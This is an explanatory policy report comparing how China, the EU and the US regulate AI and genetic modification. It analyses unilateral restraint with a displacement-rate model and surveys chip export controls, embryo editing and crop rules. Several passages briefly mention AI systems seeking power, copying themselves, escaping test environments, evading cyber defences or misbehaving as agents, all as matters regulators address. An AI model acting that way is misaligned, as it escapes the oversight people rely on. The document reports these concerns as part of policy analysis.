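# AI and biotechnology rules in China, Europe and the United States, and the problem of restraint by one country

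## What it means for one country to restrain a technology alone

Unilateral restraint occurs when a country limits research on a technology, or its use, without a matching commitment from its rivals. Its value is hardest to judge for dual-use technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and genetic modification, which serve both beneficial and harmful, often military, ends. A model that helps design a drug can also help with a cyberattack, and an experiment that explains how a virus spreads can also produce a more dangerous virus. China, the European Union and the United States regulate the two fields differently, and none is strictest on everything, so one of them is usually forbidding or slowing something that another allows.

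In September 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether to slow the development of AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. China's state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a veiled call to "contain" China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). President Donald Trump refused because the United States leads China and, in his view, must keep its lead: "whoever wins AI, wins." European governments ruled out a halt, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, although Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting.

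Trump's refusal rests on two arguments. The first is that the danger is imaginary. In The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. Anyone who believes this has no reason to want restraint from any country. The second argument is that a rival would take the lead. It holds even if the danger is real, so it is the true objection to acting alone. Amodei also took it seriously. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports an interview in which Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" of the plan was that China and other adversaries might choose not to slow down.

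The problem arose earlier in biotechnology and has drawn less attention there. In 2026 two teams described experiments on human embryos that fertility patients had donated. Both used base editing, a form of the gene-editing tool CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Kathy Niakan's group at the University of Cambridge studied a gene that governs the embryo's first days, while Dietrich Egli at Columbia University in New York introduced mutations that affect cholesterol or fetal haemoglobin. Both teams would have risked prison in Germany, where the Embryo Protection Act, the *Gesetz zum Schutz von Embryonen* (1990), sets a penalty of up to three years' imprisonment, or a fine, for using an embryo created outside the body for any purpose other than its preservation. A separate section, in the English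 text on the website of the Bundestag, the German parliament, makes it a crime to artificially change the genetic information of human germ line cells, the line of cells that runs from a fertilised egg to the egg or sperm cells of the person who grows from it.

Germany has kept the experiment out of German laboratories, but researchers in Cambridge and New York did it anyway. Whether that counts as failure depends on the purpose of the law. According to *Germline therapy and Embryo Protection Act*, a page by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, the Act's central function is to protect embryos from misuse. A country that considers such work wrong in itself still has reason to refuse to take part when others go ahead, but one that wants to reduce a danger worldwide has to consider what other countries will do.

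### Four kinds of rule

Governments can restrain a technology through rules on research, funding, products and exports, and a country can be strict on one and loose on another. The German Act is a rule on research that forbids the experiment itself, no matter who pays for it or what the result is for.

A funding rule withholds public money but lets privately funded laboratories carry on. In 1996 the US Congress began adding the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, which denies federal funds to research in which human embryos are destroyed, to its yearly spending bills. The investors in Origin Genomics, a New York startup that works on embryo editing, include a couple who also gave it three of their own embryos, all with an inherited mutation that leads to bowel cancer.

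Rules on products apply later, when somebody wants to sell or use the result. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes research that continues under such a rule. US law prohibits making babies from gene-edited embryos, and Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments that would do so. Yet Origin can legally extract stem cells from donated embryos and test gene editors on them to find one that repairs a genetic defect safely. Cathy Tie, who runs the company, hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. A strict product rule can therefore leave research unrestricted, and that research can in time produce evidence for lifting the rule. For the same reason, a count of bans can mislead. Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws prohibit heritable genome editing, meaning changes to embryos, eggs or sperm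 that pass to descendants, but we cannot tell from that figure which of them allow the laboratory work that would make it possible.

Export rules limit what foreigners may buy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips to stop Chinese firms from using them through data centres in third countries, as CNA reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The most advanced chip that China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a rule costs American sellers some business but does not slow American laboratories. On its own it is an attempt to restrain a rival, so it is not unilateral restraint as defined here. It is still relevant because a country that denies its rivals chips may think it can safely slow down at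 home. Amodei's plan combined the two, and that combination angered Beijing.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Strict rules at home can lead researchers and firms to move their work to a country with looser ones, which is called regulatory arbitrage. *Innovation and Interdependence* (2024), by the political scientists Cleo O'Brien-Udry and Tyler Pratt, sets out three conditions for a scientific breakthrough to speed up this movement: the breakthrough must raise the money or standing that researchers can expect from the work, national rules must differ, and people and firms must be free to move. Where they are not free to move, a government can be strict without driving anyone out. Some technologies need equipment that is too expensive to relocate, and governments sometimes restrict movement on purpose, as the United States did after the Second World War with travel controls on scientists who had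 nuclear weapons expertise.

When one country restricts a technology, researchers and patients can go elsewhere. Some US-based scientists took research on embryo DNA to clinics in Mexico and Ukraine to stay within federal law. South Korea tightened its rules after its most celebrated cloning researcher was found to have fabricated findings, and Korean scientists later moved their laboratories to the United States, China and Qatar. The German Act also bans egg donation, and couples go to Spain, the Czech Republic or the United States for it, as Reulmann reports in *Sollen Eizellspenden in Deutschland erlaubt werden?*. R. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears people will also travel for embryo editing. A Chinese AI firm that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country without anyone having to travel, a gap that the Commerce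 Department tried to close in November.

Cases like these show that work can move, but not how much of it does. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt found that gene scientists relocated faster to permissive countries after CRISPR arrived in 2012, but the number of relocations does not by itself measure risk.

### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the increase in an activity abroad caused by a restriction at home, divided by the decrease at home. For example, if a new law stops 40 risky projects in one country and causes 10 similar projects to start in other countries, the displacement rate is 10 divided by 40, or 25 percent, and the world has 30 fewer projects.

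Fewer projects may not mean less risk, because those abroad may be more weakly supervised. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt expect arbitrage to move work to places with looser rules, where they think researchers may be more willing to take chances that end in scandal. Suppose that each project abroad is three times as risky as one at home. The 10 new projects abroad then carry as much risk as 30 domestic ones, which cuts the law's benefit from 40 avoided domestic projects to the equivalent of 10.

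The general rule follows in a few steps. Let F be the number of projects that the law stops, d the displacement rate, and k the risk ratio, which is the risk of a project abroad divided by the risk of a project at home. Count risk in units of one domestic project. The law removes F units at home. It adds d × F projects abroad, each worth k units. Total risk therefore changes by

−F + dkF = −F(1 − dk)

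and it falls only if d × k is below one. In the example, 0.25 × 3 is 0.75, so the law passes with a quarter of its apparent benefit left. The highest displacement rate that a country can tolerate is 1/k, a third if foreign projects are three times as risky and a tenth if they are ten times as risky. If foreign laboratories happen to be safer than domestic ones, even complete displacement lowers total risk.

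With 40 projects stopped at home and a risk ratio of three, different displacement rates give these results:

| Displacement rate | Change in projects abroad | Change in risk abroad, in domestic projects | Net risk avoided, in domestic projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −25% | −10 | −30 | 70 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 25% | +10 | +30 | 10 |
| 33⅓% | +13⅓ | +40 | 0 |
| 50% | +20 | +60 | −20 (risk rises) |

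The rate can be negative, as in the top row, when rivals depend on the restrainer's own work, so that less of it at home means less abroad too. In AI, this could plausibly happen through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, as ABC News reported. If the US agencies are right, Chinese developers would have less to copy if America slowed down, which weakens the argument that a slowdown would simply hand the field to China. Copying can help a follower catch up with a leader that has stopped, but copying alone cannot put the follower ahead.

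People who oppose acting alone often say that others will do the work anyway, which is a different claim from displacement. Only projects that start because of the law count in d, not work that foreigners would have done regardless. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who wrote that if he dragged his feet, other companies' models "would develop all the same". Read literally, that is a displacement rate of zero, which makes restraint look rather effective on the arithmetic above. Liu's point still holds because the harm he has in mind does not add up project by project. He expects AI to match his skill at writing kernels, a specialised kind of low-level code, and only one company has to succeed for that to happen.

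The test therefore suits harms such as laboratory accidents, where each project adds a small chance of something going wrong. It is less suited to a race. If the danger comes from a certain system existing at all, stopping 40 projects out of 100 may only delay it, and the value of restraint then depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use it. A restriction can also pass the test and still do more harm than good, because the test considers only risk. Some of the 40 projects might have led to treatments, and a rival's progress in a dual-use technology can shift military power even if nobody has an accident.

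Some people think a country should not restrain a technology alone, because rivals will take over the work or the lead. Others want their country to act first, because its own contribution to the danger falls at once and other countries may follow. A third group would accept restraint only under an agreement that binds every serious rival at the same time. Much of the dispute depends on four questions of fact. Does research move abroad when one country restricts it? Do rivals catch up, and how long is the catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's level if the leader stops? Do other countries copy restraint, which would lower the displacement rate, perhaps below zero? Can the parties to an agreement verify that the others comply? High displacement and a short catch-up time strengthen the case against acting alone, while copying strengthens the case for going first. Without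 verification, an agreement is worth little to a government, because it cannot tell whether its rival is complying.

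## How China, the European Union and the United States regulate AI

As of December 2026, China requires companies to pass an official assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the most serious risks. Duties on AI in sensitive fields such as hiring begin there in December 2027. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but several states have their own AI laws. None of the three limits how capable a model its own developers may build.

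### China

China has no single AI act and has written a separate rule for each kind of service. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads this work and often issues rules jointly with other ministries. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) dates the rules on recommendation algorithms to 2021, on "deep synthesis" (artificial images, audio and video) to 2022, and on generative AI to 2023. The algorithm rules require platforms to guard minors against addiction and to protect workers managed by software. The generative AI measures make providers responsible for their training data and their models' output.

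Before a company opens a generative AI service to the public, it must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Products must display their filing numbers. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The CAC can fine, suspend or blacklist a provider. Local regulators have also acted against services that never filed, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

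The assessment is largely about content. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a rule in force since November 2025. Companies must check that at least 96 percent of their training material is "safe", which excludes material about subverting state power, violence, discrimination and the unlawful use of people's images. Before launch, a chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of test questions that could prompt forbidden answers. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the largest developers, helped draft the rule. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a notice people can perceive and a hidden mark.

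China's AI rules were all regulations until an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into national law. The amendment commits the state to supporting AI research and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. In April 2026 ten government departments issued a trial guideline on ethics review, also described by the University of Turku. Organisations that work on AI must set up internal review committees, and experts convened by the government must review high-risk activities, such as systems that can sway public opinion or make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake. Because the guideline covers AI activities in general, it may apply to laboratory work. The 2023 measures do not, because Article 2 exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

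China's policy on AI that escapes human control is newer and mostly takes the form of guidance. A September 2024 safety framework warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control", according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final decision. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could set strict rules for how agents behave without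 limiting how capable they become.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, took effect in stages from August 2024 and sorts AI mainly by use. It bans some practices, such as systems that exploit people's age-related vulnerabilities. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, remain legal, but their makers must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Other rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, require disclosure of deepfakes, for example (Cobalt, 2026). The Act places few or no duties on most other AI systems.

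The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Since August 2025, their providers have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervises all providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

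In 2026 the EU postponed the heaviest part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026). The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. Parliament adopted its position on the amending law on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved the law on 29 June (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, official text, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

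According to the recitals, which set out the lawmakers' reasons, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The lawmakers also state that the changes should not lower the level of protection. But for at least sixteen months, people harmed by high-risk systems will lack safeguards they would have had under the original timetable.

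Other parts of the Omnibus made the Act stricter. It widened the AI Office's enforcement powers, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) describes. Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Under Recital 12, providers are banned only from putting such systems on the market or into service, and are expressly free to develop the technical ability to generate images.

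The Act as a whole makes a similar distinction between building and selling. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and excludes military and national-security uses entirely. The rules on systemic risk, however, cover some of the development stage. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training, but does not need permission to continue. It must also consider risks from both development and use.

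### The United States

In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote that no federal law governed how the most powerful AI systems "are built, tested or deployed" (quoted in thezvi, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*). There was still no such law at the start of December. Federal policy rests on executive orders, which bind government agencies but cannot create a general licensing system for private companies.

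Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), targets state AI laws. It gives this reason: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." It objects to having 50 different regimes and singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that keep them.

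State AI laws remain enforceable despite the order unless a court or Congress overrides them, according to ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). The Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Pillsbury (2026). Before the order, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

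Laws in California, New York and Illinois make developers of frontier AI state how they handle danger and report when something goes wrong. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California goes further in another way by requiring developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from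 models that they use only internally.

The US federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give agencies up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. Trump had withdrawn a nearly identical draft in May, saying he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead over China (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The final text rules out any interpretation that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

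In September 2026 Trump ordered the term "Artificial Intelligence" replaced by "Super Intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026), so recent federal documents use the new name. Company leaders also signed a White House accord that covers both training and deployment. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities, have outside evaluators check those controls, and put a board committee in charge. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), though otherwise friendly to the president, notes that the accord does not specify what standards the controls must meet.

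### Export controls on chips and models

The US government has been much more willing to restrict foreigners. The November 2026 chip rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million in "total processing performance" to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 scores 15,832, so about 760 H200s reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain licences. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk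 that chips will be diverted.

US policy on direct sales is looser than this rule. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

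Controls on models are newer. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a licence requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained on more than 10^26 operations. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine a model's output. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Between the announcement and the rescission, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the department cited a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. The government disclaims any power to license AI, but its order in effect took both models off the market. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so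 it withdrew the models for everyone until the department reversed the decision.

China has proposed export controls of its own. A draft of 16 October 2026 would require a licence to export a model's core technology, including unpublished weights and source code, if the model meets any one of three tests: training on at least 10^26 operations, a size of at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten in public rankings. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that four Chinese models met the size test in October and that no released Chinese model met the training test. The draft would ban the export of some other AI technology, including systems that are highly successful at evading cyber defences, escaping test environments or replicating themselves, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*.

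China's Commerce Ministry says its draft licensing rules for AI exports are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The rules would also protect trade secrets in an industry that has begun to catch up with its American rivals. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences. The rules were still a draft in October, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

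### Two common beliefs

The four kinds of rule compare as follows.

| Kind of rule | China | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Trial ethics review of high-risk activities | AI Act exempts research before release; notice to the Commission for the largest models | No federal rule; California requires reports on risk from internal use |
| Funding | Law commits the state to supporting AI research | AI Act sets no funding limits | Order to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws |
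| Products | Assessment and filing before public release; labelling | Bans and model duties in force; high-risk duties from December 2027 | State laws on disclosure and incidents; voluntary federal review |
| Exports | Draft licences for leading models; registration already required | General licensing of dual-use goods; Dutch limits on chip-making machines | Licences for advanced chips and for remote access to them |

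China regulates AI products more strictly than the European Union or the United States. A public chatbot cannot launch there without clearance, and Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American ones under that system. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that regulation at home would not be unilateral disarmament for the United States, because "the reciprocity had already been there". They are right about the release of products but go too far on research. A Chinese laboratory can pass a test of political content while training ever stronger models, so an American developer that slowed its training would not be matching any requirement in Chinese law.

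They also point out that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200, although it outperforms the domestic chips available to them, and argue that a country racing as hard as it could would not refuse the better chip. But a country might refuse it if it expected a long race and wanted a chip industry that Washington could not cut off.

The belief that Europe restrains frontier research is better supported, but the AI Act is weak evidence for it. The Act exempts research, its duties for model developers began only in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Europe already trailed the United States and China by then. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour regulation, still cite Europe's "barely existent frontier tech companies" as a warning against too much of it, though they also blame scarce venture capital. An investor may well decline to fund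 a model that will be expensive to sell, so a product rule can discourage research without forbidding it. Nobody has shown how large that effect is, and a shortage of capital would have much the same result.

### Limits on building a more capable model

The only rules meant to slow the development of stronger models are American export controls, which restrict Chinese developers, not American ones. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations as of October, a fifth of the threshold in Beijing's draft, and China remained short of computing power compared with the United States. Whether the controls have slowed China much is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap narrowed while Washington tightened them.

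In the United States, the slowdowns so far have been the companies' own decisions. A ban on public funding, like the one Congress applied to embryo research, would have little effect on AI because private money pays for American frontier models. Graylin and Rosenwasser put spending on AI infrastructure by the largest technology firms at roughly $725 billion in 2026. No government has capped frontier training, so nobody has been able to measure the displacement rate of such a cap. Estimates have to rely on evidence from other technologies or on reasoning about what Chinese laboratories would do.

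Some American proposals would prevent states from imposing a cap. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would have let states regulate how people use AI but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months. In September, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for federal safety testing without any such limit on the states, and for international coordination on the pace of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

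Others are trying to restrict development itself. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier AI development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). Meanwhile, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Lau and colleagues still list as pending. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Federal law would then regulate work inside AI laboratories for the first time, though companies could continue that work if they disclosed it and submitted to the audits.

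## How the three regulate genetic modification and risky biology

Europe's reputation for strict biotechnology rules is accurate for crops, and China's reputation for lax ones is partly accurate for experimental treatments in hospitals. The reputations are wrong on heritable genome editing, since China can punish the implantation of an edited embryo more severely than Germany can. None of the three is clearly strictest on dangerous pathogens. The United States has cut off public funding most sharply, while China and the EU rely more on laws that also bind private laboratories.

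### Crops

The EU's main legislation on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) dates from 2001 and regulates organisms according to how they were made. Anyone who wants to sell a modified plant needs a risk assessment and an authorisation first. According to the European Commission, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that this legislation also covers organisms made with newer mutagenesis techniques, which include gene editing. A breeder who changes one letter of a plant's own DNA has therefore needed the same approval as one who adds a gene from a bacterium. In a commentary for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Elly Rostoum wrote that the ruling had "all but barred" edited crops from the European market.

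The EU has since changed the law. Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July but applies only from 17 July 2028, and until then the GMO rules still cover edited plants. Before that date, the Commission must also write the detailed rules for checking a plant's status.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the two categories that the regulation creates. Category 1 is for plants with a small number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, the plant is exempt from the GMO rules, though its seed bags must carry a label. Category 2 is for plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label on the final product. Governments may ban the cultivation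 of category 2 plants on their own territory. A plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide always belongs in category 2, however small the edit.

The new EU law on genomic plants only partly moves from judging the process to judging the final plant, although the Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes it as such a move. Organic farmers may not use a category 1 plant, but they may use a conventionally bred one with the same mutation. The law also covers only plants without genes from species they could not cross with. Transgenic plants, which have such genes, stay under the 2001 legislation, as do all modified animals and microorganisms, according to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*.

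The United States has officially followed the opposite principle since 1986, regulating biotechnology products by their characteristics under existing laws. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains how three agencies divide the work. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) handles risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency handles pesticides, including those that a plant makes itself, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles food and feed. The FDA's consultation on foods from engineered plants is voluntary.

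USDA's rules fit the principle badly. They apply to an engineered plant if a plant pest (an organism that can harm plants) supplied some of its genetic material or carried that material into it. Breeders often use a bacterium of this kind as the carrier, so the method frequently determines whether the rules apply. In 2020 USDA tried to fix this by exempting plants that conventional breeding could have produced. The remaining reviews took 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would "escape any oversight". On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the 2020 rule because USDA had broken the law on how agencies make rules, which restored the older regulations.

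USDA's rules on engineered plants were still in force in November 2026, when the department opened comments on two petitions described in Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026). One company wants to free an insect-resistant corn from the rules, and another wants the same for a soybean that makes cow's milk proteins. Europe legislated an exemption for edited plants eighteen months after an American court removed a similar one. The Trump administration wants to restore the American exemption or adopt something looser. In its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), USDA wrote that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct risks from engineered plants, and it asked whether it should keep treating them separately. It had planned to propose new exemptions in July 2026 but had published nothing by 3 August,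 according to the National Law Review's *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026).

China's gene-editing rules fall somewhere between Europe's and those of the United States, as MoFo's *March*, a law firm's roundup of such rules, also concludes. In January 2022, China's agriculture ministry issued guidelines with a lighter review for edited plants that contain no foreign DNA, though developers still need a biosafety certificate. The ministry granted ten certificates in 2023 and 2024: five for soybeans, two each for corn and wheat, and one for rice. After certification, a developer still needs regional and production trials, approval of the variety, and licences to produce and sell the seed, according to Caixin's *Beijing Backs Gene-Edited Crops in Major High-Tech Farming Push* (2026). Edited wheat and rice can get stuck at that stage because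 China lacks registration standards for them, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *China*, a page on an advocacy site that draws on USDA reports. The ministry stopped publishing new certificates in 2025, so outsiders can no longer count them. It has approved no edited animals for food.

One soybean has gone through two of these systems. Qi Biodesign, a Beijing company, edited a gene that the plant already had and so raised its content of oleic acid, a healthier fat, above 80 percent. It received a Chinese certificate in January 2024 and a USDA exemption in late May, about six months before the court struck down the rule behind it. A developer starting now with a similar plant would face these requirements:

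| Jurisdiction | What an edited soybean with no foreign DNA needs |
| --- | --- |
| EU, until 16 July 2028 | GMO risk assessment, authorisation, traceability and labelling |
| EU, from 17 July 2028 | Verification as category 1 and labelled seed bags; no organic use |
| United States | No USDA permit unless a plant pest is involved; voluntary FDA consultation |
| China | Biosafety certificate, field trials, variety approval, production and sales licences |

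China was long almost as cautious as Europe about older kinds of modified crops. Its farmers were on track to plant 40 to 50 million mu of modified corn in 2025 (about 3 million hectares), up from roughly 10 million mu the year before (Malaya, 2025). That is only about 7 percent of China's corn area, against more than 90 percent in the United States and Brazil, according to Tridge's *China's GM-corn trial yields mixed results*. The limits are loosening. The ministry's first two lists of approved varieties came with a reminder that planting had to fit national arrangements, but the next list left it out, according to USDA's *New Genetically Modified Corn and Soybean Variety Registration List Published* (2025).

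### Heritable genome editing

All three prevent doctors from starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but by very different legal means. When news broke in November 2018 that a Chinese researcher had edited the embryos of twin girls, China's existing ban carried only weak penalties. The Library of Congress (2018) found that the relevant ethics guidelines contained no penalties, that a medical institution could be fined up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300), and that the Criminal Law did not clearly cover the case.

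China has outlawed implanting edited or cloned human embryos into a human or animal body since 1 March 2021, under a new section of Article 336 of its criminal law, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*. The penalty is up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to seven years in especially serious ones. Germany's Embryo Protection Act allows up to five years for altering the germ line. A Chinese ethics guideline of July 2024 was at least the fourth national restatement of the ban, by the count of Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, in BioNews' *China's ethics guidelines*. The guideline calls any clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not permitted", according to Wang (2024), *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing*.

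In Times Higher Education's *China 'must close gene editing loopholes'* (2023), Zhang warned that China's new ethics rules did not cover research funded by industry, philanthropists or crowdfunding. The 2024 guideline could not close this gap, because the committee that wrote it had lost its administrative role and become a body of academic experts. The 2026 hospital regulation, described below, probably closes part of it, since it covers clinical research regardless of who funds it. Article 336 criminalizes only the implantation of edited embryos, and the Library of Congress concluded in 2018 that Chinese researchers could edit embryos in the laboratory if they obtained approvals and ethics reviews. A Chinese scientist may therefore do embryo-editing experiments that would be crimes in Germany.

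The American ban has a weaker legal basis. Congress has not made it a crime to edit an embryo for a pregnancy. Instead, it bars the FDA from reviewing trials that would do this, and no trial may start without FDA review. The bar is part of the agency's yearly budget law, so it lapses if Congress leaves it out. Rostoum notes that the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, also refuses to fund any editing of human embryos, even in the laboratory.

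The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation forbids gene therapy trials that would change a participant's germ line in any member state, but each country sets its own rules on embryo research. Germany forbids it, while Sweden and Belgium permit it under supervision. One of the two experiments of 2026 took place in Cambridge, in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU and licenses embryo research itself. Of the countries compared here, Germany has the strictest rules on research, China has the strictest punishments, and the United States has the ban that is easiest to undo.

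### Experimental gene and cell therapy

Most gene and cell therapy treats one patient and changes nothing that their children would inherit. In CAR-T therapy, for example, doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer. Such a treatment can still kill the patient, so regulators must decide who has to approve the first attempts in people.

In the United States, even a single doctor who wants to run a trial must apply to the FDA, which then has 30 days to stop it. The doctor needs the agency's permission to charge participants, and can generally charge only enough to cover the cost. In the EU, a sponsor applies through one portal, and national authorities and ethics committees decide. Participants normally pay nothing. If the therapy contains a genetically modified virus or cell, the sponsor may also need clearance under GMO law, which reflects Europe's caution about crops and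 can delay trials, including those of cancer treatments.

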